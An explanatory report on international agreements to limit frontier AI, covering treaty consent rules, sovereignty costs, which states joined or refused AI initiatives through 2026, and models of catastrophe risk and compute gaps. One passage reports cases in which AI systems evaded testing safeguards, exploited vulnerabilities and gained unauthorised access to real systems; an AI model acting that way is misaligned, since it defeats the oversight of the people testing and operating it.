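# Partial Global Control of AI: What Happens When Countries Refuse to Give Up Sovereignty

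## What partial control of AI means

Partial global control of AI means that an international agreement to limit, inspect or steer artificial intelligence binds some of the countries that matter but not others. Suppose the United States and China agree that no developer on their territory will train an AI system with more than a set amount of computing power. A third country, which has fewer chips but enough to attempt a training run above that limit, declines to sign. The agreement holds back the two leading national programmes, but it also gives the third country time to catch up.

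The case is invented, but it resembles published proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a full draft treaty in which the United States and China lead a coalition that stops AI from advancing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The two countries are the first members of the council that runs the agreement. Others with leverage over AI may join them, but the drafters think a small number of parties can decide more quickly and flexibly.

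Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an agreement that the NATO countries and China sign while some weaker but still capable states stay out. Finke treats this as the pessimistic case, since signatories would probably press everyone else to join. The danger is that one of these outsiders acquires enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. Finke therefore recommends setting the notice period for withdrawal at four months and no longer, so that members can still stay ahead of the outsider.

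Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Compute is the computing power that developers need to train or run a system, and it usually comes from specialised chips. Engineers measure the compute used in a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one step of arithmetic. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) anyone can download and run. China releases several of its leading models this way, as Stauffacher (2026) points out in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, and Switzerland's Apertus model also comes with its training data and methods. A later treaty cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. This is one reason why borders do little to contain access to many models, even though a handful of countries develop advanced AI and its chips, as Klein and Patrick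 (2024) observe in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*.

### Four kinds of control measure

A control measure is any rule or tool for limiting, inspecting or steering how people build or use AI. The four kinds are limits on development, controls on hardware, rules on use, and verification. Most serious proposals combine several of them.

Limits on development, such as the training cap in the opening case, restrict what anyone may create. Stauffacher, writing for the Geneva foundation ICT4Peace, proposes binding rules for systems that are trained with more than roughly 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP and have capabilities well beyond those of earlier systems. The European Union's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP pose a "systemic risk", and an American executive order of 2023, since rescinded, used a threshold of 10^26. Compute is convenient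 to measure but an imperfect proxy for danger. Finke notes that even a cap below current levels would not pause AI, because better data and algorithms get more out of the same compute. Stauffacher wants periodic review of the threshold for the same reason.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes controlling AI hardware through a "Secure Compute Agreement". One reason for states to join would be to keep their access to advanced AI chips. Members would not tolerate an insecure "compute haven", the AI counterpart of a tax haven. The paper acknowledges that such a regime creates incentives to smuggle chips, develop algorithms that need less compute, and build domestic chip industries. Finke describes proposals that go further, in which signatories jointly hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt development by withholding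 its key.

Rules on use govern what people do with an AI system, rather than the system itself. Examples are the AI Act's bans on social scoring and on emotion recognition in workplaces, which Klein and Patrick list. A treaty against some military application would be another. Such rules have to cover every user, while a limit on development has to cover only the few organisations able to train a frontier model.

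Verification means checking whether a state keeps its commitments. It restricts nothing by itself, but rivals who distrust each other are unlikely to accept the other measures without it. Verification can also be one-sided. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a fictional scenario in which an American company, working with its government, builds a system that can do almost all remote work. China, fearing what comes next, threatens war, and the two countries agree to let China check that American development is going slowly. Nearly all the monitoring falls on the United States because China has little compute to monitor.

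### Why treaties bind only states that consent

No world legislature can impose any of this. Under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement that sets out how treaties work, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for an outside state without that state's consent. An outside state's silence counts as assent to a right that others offer it (Article 36), but a duty arises only if the state expressly accepts it in writing (Article 35). The signatories of a training cap could therefore promise the third country a share of the benefits, but they could not bind it to the cap unless it accepted in writing.

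The principle is older than the Convention. Hathaway (2007), in *International Delegation and State Sovereignty*, traces it to the 1927 *Lotus* judgment, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice held that the rules binding on states come from their own free will. The International Court of Justice applied the same idea to weapons in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States, ruling that states have to observe only the limits on armaments that they have accepted.

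States can also consent to a treaty only in part, so an agreement can have gaps even among the states that sign it. A state that has signed but not yet ratified a treaty must only refrain from acts that would defeat its purpose, and that duty ends if the state makes clear that it will not join. Ratification depends on domestic politics. In the United States it requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so a treaty the president signs may never be ratified. A state may also join with a reservation, which exempts it from a particular clause, unless the treaty forbids reservations or the exemption would defeat the treaty's purpose. An amendment does not bind a party that rejects it, unless the treaty provides otherwise (Article 40). This rule matters more for AI than for most subjects because a compute threshold will need revising at least every few years. If the treaty doesn't include a procedure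 for revising it, each party can reject the new threshold and keep the old one.

States that haven't signed a treaty can still become bound by one of its rules if that rule becomes customary law, the rules that states come to follow as a matter of legal duty. Article 38 allows for this. But custom usually takes years to form, so it may lag behind frontier AI, which changes from month to month.

The main exception to the consent rule is the Security Council. Under Article 25 of the United Nations Charter, members agree to carry out the Council's decisions. Once the Council finds a threat to the peace, it can order economic and diplomatic measures under Article 41 or authorise force under Article 42, and the Charter's protection of domestic affairs does not block such enforcement. Every member consented to this arrangement in advance by joining the organisation, but the Council can still impose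 a specific duty that a government never agreed to.

The closest precedent for AI is UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted unanimously on 28 April 2004. As Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) explains, it obliges every UN member to take steps against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, especially to non-state actors. Negotiating it took seven months, far less than a treaty usually needs. According to Ahlström, in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*, most of the delegations that spoke on the draft agreed that its substance was important, but most also had reservations about the Council legislating for other states. Some lawyers argued that the Charter lets the Council only make recommendations on armaments in general. Ahlström finds nothing in the Charter that clearly puts the resolution beyond the Council's powers, but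 adds that the best sign of whether states accept such a resolution is how far they carry it out.

So the Council could, in principle, declare uncontrolled frontier training a threat to the peace and order every country to stop it. But a substantive decision needs the votes of nine of the fifteen members, including the concurring votes of the five permanent ones: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council is seeking a peaceful settlement, but not when it is voting on enforcement, so a permanent member can veto measures against itself or an ally. A resolution could legally bind the third country in the opening case if it were a Gulf state with a large stock of imported chips and no protector among the five, but not if it were Russia, which could veto the resolution. The Council also could not hold the United States or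 China to the cap if either changed its mind.

### Sovereignty, legal and practical

Governments that refuse an agreement often appeal to sovereignty, which Krasner (2013) divides into three kinds in *Recognition: organized hypocrisy once again*. International legal sovereignty is recognition by other states, which gives a country the standing to make treaties. Westphalian sovereignty is autonomy, meaning that no outside body makes decisions for the country's institutions. Domestic sovereignty is effective control over what happens within and across the country's borders. A country can have any of these without the others. The members of the European Union all have full recognition, and they used it to give up autonomy by accepting a supranational court and majority voting.

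A state that signs an AI treaty keeps its legal sovereignty, because signing is an exercise of it. Any loss is of practical autonomy. Effective control also matters, though it gets less attention in arguments about refusal. A government may sign in good faith and be unable to find out what the data centres on its soil are running. Krasner argued in *Sovereignty* (1999) that rulers are driven more by a desire to stay in power than by devotion to international principles, and that states have never been as sovereign as some suppose. If so, we learn little from a government's appeal to sovereignty until we know which loss it has in mind.

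Political scientists call such losses sovereignty costs. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, whom Hathaway quotes, use the term broadly, from "simple differences in outcome on particular issues" through lost authority over a whole field to deeper encroachments on the state. Hathaway finds this too broad, because on a literal reading any law that changes a state's behaviour imposes a sovereignty cost, and prefers a definition based on reduced autonomy. Hathaway also thinks critics exaggerate these costs. States choose to delegate authority and can nearly always take it back, so a treaty body controls them only for as long as they agree. Some problems remain even with consent, because the officials who give it may not be the ones who normally make the law, a country's preferences may change, the treaty body may stretch its mandate, and a stronger state may have pressured the country into agreeing.

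The broader reading is more useful for AI, because a government deciding whether to join considers everything it would give up. The sovereignty cost of a control measure is then the secrecy, freedom of decision or freedom of action that a state loses by accepting it. A state gives up secrecy when it admits an inspector to a data centre, freedom of action when it accepts a training cap, and freedom of decision when it lets a panel of outside experts decide when the cap may rise. Finke expects states to be less willing to accept such a panel, because it might weigh the risks differently from the governments it binds. Assessments of AI's risks and benefits change faster than those in most policy fields, so a government may reasonably want a way out of an agreement based on outdated evidence. Finke also argues that states will give up more when they fear the alternative more, and cites the inspections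 of nuclear sites that governments agreed to under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The current phrase "sovereign AI" confuses this a little because it has several meanings. Stauffacher splits it into control over data centres and cloud services, the ambition to train frontier-class models at home, and the right to set national rules. A country could pursue control over data centres and still sign the cap in the opening case without much difficulty, but the ambition to train frontier models conflicts with the cap.

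### Three measures of coverage

Coverage is the share of the risky activity, not the share of countries, that an agreement's rules reach. Counting signatures can therefore mislead badly. Stauffacher repeats a UN advisory body's count of 118 countries that belong to none of the major AI governance initiatives. That is a serious gap in representation, but the count is a poor guide to how much frontier training the rules cover if hardly any of those countries do it.

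A hypothetical world of 190 states shows how far the measures can diverge. Three states hold 50, 30 and 10 per cent of all frontier compute, and the other 187 share the remaining 10 per cent. Each state's share of frontier training matches its share of compute. In one version, 150 of the smaller states, which together hold 6 per cent of the compute, sign a training cap with no exemptions. In another, only the three large states sign, and they exempt their military programmes, which account for 30 per cent of their training.

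| Measure | Agreement of 150 states | Agreement of three states |
|---|---|---|
| Share of states | 79% | 1.6% |
| Share of capability (frontier compute) | 6% | 90% |
| Share of conduct (training the rules reach) | 6% | 63% |

The last row shows coverage, which is each party's share of the activity multiplied by the fraction of it that the rules apply to, summed over all parties. For the three large states, coverage is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63 per cent. Even with a generous military exemption, their agreement covers about ten times as much training as the agreement with fifty times as many members.

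However, the ranking depends on what the rule covers. Suppose the agreement bans a use of AI that is distributed according to population rather than chips. If the 150 states have 60 per cent of the world's users and the three have 25 per cent, the large agreement covers more than twice as much of that use, even if neither agreement has exemptions.

Coverage can also fall without anyone leaving. Suppose the states with 50 and 30 per cent sign the cap while the one with 10 per cent refuses, as in the opening case. With no exemptions, the cap covers 80 per cent of frontier training. If the refusing state then buys enough chips to increase the world's total by a quarter, and nobody else buys any, coverage falls to 64 per cent.

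## Which countries have joined AI agreements and which have refused

In 2024, a UN advisory body counted 118 countries that belonged to none of seven major AI governance initiatives that governments had launched outside the UN. These initiatives included the OECD's AI principles and the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union had agreed to at a British summit in 2023. The G7 members belonged to all seven initiatives, while most of the 118 countries were in the developing world.

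Most countries could not join several of the older AI initiatives, but participation has since widened. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to every member state. China has founded an AI organisation with ten African members, and Kenya, South Africa and Sierra Leone have signed texts that European governments led. At the General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). As of December 2026, the most important absentees are governments that have refused to join, including some with a great deal of AI to govern.

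### The United States

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, about sixty countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and the United Kingdom declined. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The British government, by contrast, thought the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

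By June 2026 the American objection had become a general doctrine. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) covers the second summit of Pax Silica, a US-led coalition to secure AI supply chains. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state responsible for economic growth, presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity there and urged governments to stop treating AI mainly as something to restrict. Some governments want "digital sovereignty", meaning domestic control over every layer of the technology. Helberg instead proposed "innovation sovereignty", which a country has if it can contribute to the next breakthroughs, even if it relies on trusted partners for much of the rest.

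Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau justified rejecting international oversight by arguing that companies, not governments, had built frontier AI in America, and that no state-directed rival could keep pace with free-market countries working together. He called global AI governance through the UN or China's planned organisation a "myth", and said that more than 20 countries supported the Opportunity initiative.

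Helberg has a point about cost, since hardly any country could build every layer of the technology itself. But innovation sovereignty also requires partners to depend on American suppliers, and they had just seen that access can be cut off. *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (Tao and Sun, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a Reuters report that on 12 June, thirteen days before Helberg spoke, the US government moved to block non-US residents from Anthropic's most advanced models on national security grounds. Anthropic abruptly suspended access to the models worldwide, and European lawmakers renewed their calls for digital independence.

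The United States does sign agreements when they suit this doctrine. In November 2026 it joined nine partners in another Pax Silica declaration. Sputnik's *美国与其他九个国家签署保护人工智能技术的宣言* (2026), a Chinese-language report from Russian state media, lists them as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The signatories promise to protect the goods, software, materials and know-how in the AI supply chain, along with the ports, communications and energy supplies it relies on. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the declaration provides for five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions. It aims to keep AI development secure and does not seek to slow it.

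The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI. After President Trump and President Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general.) A meeting of the dialogue is due by November. It is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Both governments confirmed the plan, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), although the Chinese statement was only one page long and the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

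On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported his remarks and noted that Trump, who had agreed to the alert system, was reluctant to add guardrails because the United States might lose its lead. A week later, the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). So far, the two countries have given up almost no sovereignty under the arrangement because each government decides for itself what to report, which probably helps to explain why two rivals could agree on it.

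### China

China's government supports rules made through the UN and objects to rules made by smaller groups. In July 2026 its delegation submitted a position paper to a new UN forum on information technology security. The paper deals mainly with cyberspace, although the Global Times headline refers to "equal AI sovereignty". Tao and Sun summarise the paper as saying that every country has the right to choose how it develops AI and whose AI products it uses, that no country should have to take sides, and that none should pursue technological monopolies or exclusive arrangements.

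The paper also proposes a global system for testing how much cybersecurity risk large AI models pose. This is in tension with the right to choose one's own path. The tests would control very little unless they had consequences, and those consequences would restrict the choices that the paper defends.

On 16 July, a few days before that forum opened, China and its partners founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports 29 founding members, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) also names Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and counts ten African and twelve Asian countries among the founders.

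Stan (2026) reports in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* that the organization's founding document is a treaty. A treaty has legal weight that the American and European declarations of 2026 lack, but it can still bind its parties to very little. Xinhua lists the organization's aims as promoting cooperation and global governance, and ensuring that AI is beneficial, safe and fair. None of these aims limits what a member may train or requires it to admit inspectors.

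It is therefore hard to judge how much China would give up for UN governance. A ban on exclusive arrangements would help China whatever its government thinks about AI risk, because the country faces American export controls on chips. The proposal for global testing is better evidence that China would accept limits, because Chinese developers would presumably have to submit to the tests. But China has not signed the two European-led texts of autumn 2026 that cover testing in more detail.

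### Europe, Canada and the United Kingdom

European countries already have the strictest rules. The EU's AI Act binds all 27 member states, and the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models and fine their providers. The Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation with many members outside the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024. The EU, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan have signed it, as did the United States under President Biden. The convention binds states that ratify it, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It excludes national defence and lets parties exempt their national security work.

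The most direct request for international control of frontier AI came from Finland and Norway on 21 September 2026. The President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) bases the request on recent cases in which capable AI systems got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real systems. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, with independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

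Reports disagree about how many countries signed. The official text has 22 signatures from 20 countries and the European Commission, because both the president and the prime minister of Finland signed. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission. That count may include a late endorsement, since the call remains open. The original 20 include Germany, Spain, Canada, Kenya, Türkiye, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Kazakhstan also signed, two months after helping to found WAICO, so a country can belong to both camps. The United States, China, the United Kingdom and France had not signed at the launch.

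France led the Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026, which is unrelated to the statement that the United States refused in February 2025. The version published by the Government of the Netherlands as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and France's Mistral AI. The developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build in ways to shut a model down, even during training and internal use. They also promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them a good deal of discretion.

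The United States did not sign the declaration, but four American companies did, including two that build some of the most capable models in the world. This is an unusual way around a government's refusal. However, a company that breaks its promise risks only its reputation, unless national law imposes the same duty. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power.

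The United Kingdom has changed its position more than most countries. It refused to sign in Paris in February 2025 but signed there in November 2026, and a week later it was among the signatories of the Pax Silica declaration. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a single set of global principles and standards (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the UK Prime Minister's Office (November 2026) calls the agreement it wants a "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham says it is needed because AI may soon be able to improve itself without human direction.

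### Developing countries and the UN

Governments outside the leading AI powers disagree with one another about as much as the United States and the European Union do. In statements that Jahangir and Hendrix collected from the UN General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026, President Erdoğan of Türkiye called a common legal framework long overdue and urged countries to move faster towards a UN convention on AI. President Milei of Argentina, by contrast, promised not to regulate in advance and to offer limited liability to companies that work with AI agents. In his view, government control over innovation gives some people the power to limit what everyone else can create.

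Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, delivering the president's statement, refused to "surrender our technological future to paranoia" and pointed to what AI could do for health, education and farming. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models in line with its own goals. His language was close to that of China's position paper, but India signed the American-led declaration on supply chains two months later. Pakistan takes calls to slow frontier AI seriously but worries that a slowdown could become gatekeeping.

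Other governments asked mainly for a say in the rules or a share of the technology. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados wanted every state to have the chance to shape the rules. South Africa wanted Africa to help write them and tied its claim to the continent's critical minerals. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, which mentioned its cobalt, backed the UN dialogue and a proposed fund for building capacity. Bangladesh asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access. None of these requests is a refusal to join, but a treaty that only capped AI training would give these governments little of what they asked for.

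The UN is the one forum where all these countries have a seat. Its new scientific panel assesses evidence and its dialogue is for exchanging views, but neither can bind a state. The dialogue next meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. At a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to go further and develop a multilateral framework within a year, with independent and credible oversight. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips to give countries a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). But Guterres leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), so someone else will have to press states to meet the deadline.

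### Do commitments weaken as membership widens?

The table sets out the main civilian agreements and proposals as they stood in December 2026. Talks on autonomous weapons run separately.

| Initiative | Members | Notable absentees | Binding? | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Signed by the EU, UK, US, Canada, Japan and others | China, India, Russia | Yes, once ratified | Parties report on themselves |
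| Paris summit statement (February 2025) | About 60 countries, including China and India | US, UK | No | None |
| UN panel and dialogue (2025) | Open to all UN members | None formally, but the US rejects UN governance of AI | No | None |
| WAICO (July 2026) | 29, including China, Russia, Brazil and Indonesia | US, most of Europe | Yes, as a treaty | None announced |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (September 2026) | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | US, China, UK, France, India | No | Asks for a body that could enable it |
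| US-China dialogue (September 2026) | 2 | Everyone else | No published obligations | None |
| Paris Declaration (November 2026) | 9 states and 9 companies | US, China, Germany, India | No | Independent evaluation of models, with caveats |
| Pax Silica declaration (November 2026) | 10, including the US, UK, India and Japan | China, all EU states | No | None announced |
| Manchester Compact (proposed for 2027) | None yet | Not applicable | Undecided | Independent checks proposed |

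Larger groups have sometimes made weaker commitments, as might be expected when a text has to satisfy more reluctant governments. Sixty countries agreed on general aims in February 2025, while the nine states and nine companies of November 2026 agreed on shutdown mechanisms. The UN dialogue is open to everyone and requires no commitments from its participants.

But the smallest agreements are among the weakest. The United States and China have promised to talk and to warn each other, but they have not defined the terms. On 12 November 2026 the United Kingdom and Norway, close allies with similar views on AI safety, agreed to share testing practices and make their approaches to AI governance more compatible. Yet the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that the agreement creates no rights or obligations. The strictest rules,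 those of the EU, bind 27 countries that had accepted a common court and majority voting long before AI became an issue.

The Paris Declaration of November 2026 is slightly stronger in the version with more states. The version in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) has six states and lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent priorities. The Dutch version has nine states and adds verification to the list. This may be only a drafting change, but including three more governments evidently did not require a weaker text.

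To understand who joins these agreements, it is more useful to look at what each government would have to give up than to count members. The twenty countries that want an institution to enable verification are home to few of the developers it would inspect. The two countries with most of those developers have signed up to dialogue and alerts, and the United States has also signed up to supply-chain protection. Something similar happened inside the EU in 2023, when negotiators were settling the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation through codes of conduct. France and Germany each had a promising developer to protect, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha respectively.

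A change of government can also shift a country's position, even if its share of the world's compute stays the same. The United States already led the world in AI under President Biden, when it signed both the Bletchley Declaration and the Council of Europe convention. Those texts required little of American developers, but the Trump administration has rejected others that required no more.

None of these agreements contains an international training cap, so the coverage of such a cap, in the terms of the earlier example, is zero. The Manchester Compact will test how much more the leading states might accept. The G20 works by consensus, and its members include the United States, China, India, Türkiye and Argentina, so Burnham will need the agreement of governments that currently want incompatible things. The independent checks would be the easiest part to drop.

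## How much risk an uncovered country leaves

Suppose a country with 5 per cent of the world's frontier compute stays outside a training cap that every other country accepts, leaving 95 per cent covered. If the danger is that developers cut corners because their rivals are hurrying, each country that accepts the cap reduces the pressure. The outsider adds only a little, and the agreement has dealt with most of the problem. But if the danger is that one developer builds a system nobody can switch off, the outsider's 5 per cent may be enough to build it, even if every other country complies.

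### Three ways efforts add up

Economists treat safety from a shared danger as a public good, meaning that nobody can keep others from benefiting and one country's benefit leaves no less for the rest. They traditionally assumed that the amount of such a good is the sum of what everyone contributes. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets only as much as the smallest contributor provides, while under the best-shot rule everyone gets as much as the largest provides.

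The economist Scott Barrett, author of *Why Cooperate?* (2007), gives an example of each rule in Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*. Climate change depends on the total of all countries' emissions. Deflecting an asteroid would take one successful effort, and one country would have good reason to pay for it alone. Eradicating smallpox needed every country's cooperation. The last case of endemic smallpox was in Somalia in 1977, and the disease would still exist if health workers had not isolated the patient and vaccinated the patient's contacts.

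Racing between AI developers works roughly like climate change. Each developer that hurries gives the others a reason to hurry, so the pressure to hurry falls as more of them slow down. The comparison is only rough because a close rival creates more pressure than a distant one.

Safety research is more like the asteroid. If a laboratory in one country finds a reliable way to keep powerful AI under control and publishes it, every other country can use it, including those that refused to sign anything. But the method protects people only from the projects that adopt it, so its benefit can still depend on the least careful developer.

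Loss of control over an AI system is the weakest-link case. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose draft treaty was described earlier, argue that one incautious project outside the agreement could cancel out every member's restraint. They still think partial membership can work, provided the members control the supply of advanced chips.

In theory, weakest-link problems should be the easiest to solve. A country that neglects its part loses the benefit itself, so it can't leave the job to others. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found, in experiments with groups of players, the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule. But the payoffs in such experiments give every player a stake in the result. A government that considers loss of control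 far-fetched sees nothing to lose by staying out. Some governments are also unable to do their part. Barrett doubted that the world could have eradicated smallpox after 1991, when Somalia's government fell.

### The chance of at least one catastrophe

A strict weakest-link rule is too simple for AI because careful projects can fail too. Suppose that project i has a probability pᵢ of causing a catastrophe in a given year. It avoids one with probability 1 − pᵢ. If the projects' failures are independent, the probability that all of them avoid one is the product of those terms, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

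1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ).

The figures below are illustrative, since nobody has measured these probabilities. Nine of ten projects are in countries that might join an agreement, and the tenth is in a country that will not. The agreement would cut the annual risk posed by each of the nine from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent.

| Risk from each of the nine | Risk from the tenth | Chance of a catastrophe in one year | Chance over ten years |
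|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 18.3% | 87% |
| 0.2% | 2% | 3.8% | 32% |
| 2% | 10% | 25.0% | 94% |
| 0.2% | 10% | 11.6% | 71% |

If the outsider is no more reckless than the members were before the agreement, the agreement removes about four-fifths of the total annual risk. If the outsider runs an annual risk of 10 per cent, the agreement removes just over half. Further effort by the members would then achieve little. Shutting down all nine of their projects would lower the total only from 11.6 to 10 per cent, while persuading the outsider to halve its risk would lower it to 6.7 per cent.

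The assumption of independence matters because projects that share a flawed method may fail in the same circumstances. In the extreme case, the careful projects fail only when the reckless one does, and the total risk is 10 per cent with or without the agreement.

The agreement may also change how the outsider behaves. The outsider may take more care if it feels less pressure to race, but it may take more risks if it sees a chance to overtake the others. If its annual risk rose from 10 to about 24 per cent, the increase would cancel the whole benefit of the agreement.

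Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a case in which one country's restraint raises the risk to the world. A leading country caps the monthly risk that its own developers may run, while a follower six months behind keeps racing. The cap lowers the risk from the leader's projects, but it slows the leader most in the late stages, when AI is most capable, so the follower catches up at the most dangerous point. Gan's inputs are assumptions too, including a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe if nobody slows down, so the model shows that restraint can raise the risk but not how likely this is.

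### How countries share the world's compute

There are no real figures for the risk, but there are reasonable estimates of who has the means to build frontier AI. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of studies by the research group Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 estimate based largely on customs records. By that estimate, 72 per cent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18 per cent for all other countries. If training is divided in the same way as compute, a cap that only the United States and China signed, with no exemptions, would cover roughly four-fifths of training.

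AI compute is distributed differently by owner than by location. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, while five American companies owned 71 per cent. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all China's compute.

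These national totals do not show how large a system a country can train, because developers usually train a model on chips in one place or a few linked places. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, whereas China's national compute is nearer 14 per cent of America's on the customs figures. National totals also include many chips that do other work. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that a large part of the world's supply goes to users other than the leading developers.

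A country's share of the world's compute is a fair guide to how much it matters for racing pressure, but the number of chips it has matters more than its share for loss of control. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so a country with just 1 per cent would have 171,000, twice as many as Horinger.

Barnett (2026), of MIRI, estimates in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips. By that measure, a country with 1 per cent of the world's compute could already attempt a training run if it gathered its chips in one place. Barnett thinks diplomacy, economic pressure or the threat of force might be enough to manage a few uncooperative states, but not if they hold too much untracked hardware.

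### How long a compute advantage lasts

A country that has too little compute to build a dangerous AI system today can wait, because better algorithms and data reduce the amount required each year. Suppose the country has one sixteenth of the compute it needs, which is close to the ratio between Horinger and Colossus 2. If the requirement halves every 8 months, the country will have enough after four halvings, or 32 months.

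If the outsider is also buying or making chips, it arrives sooner:

months until arrival = log₂(gap) ÷ (1/h + 1/d),

where h is the number of months in which the requirement halves and d is the number in which the outsider's compute doubles. With a gap of 16, a halving time of 8 months and a doubling time of 12, the result is 4 ÷ (1/8 + 1/12), or about 19 months.

The figure of 8 months is out of date. It comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the study's result as 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The 2024 study also covered only pretraining, the first stage of training, and much of the recent progress has come from later stages.

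Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay from February 2026, gives a newer estimate that counts all the stages. Its best guess is that the compute requirement falls tenfold each year, halving about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the outsider arrives after 14 months, or 11 if its compute doubles yearly. The essay gives an 80 per cent range of twofold to fiftyfold a year and warns that its best guess might change from one day to the next. Developers rarely publish how much compute they used, and benchmarks become too easy too quickly to support long comparisons.

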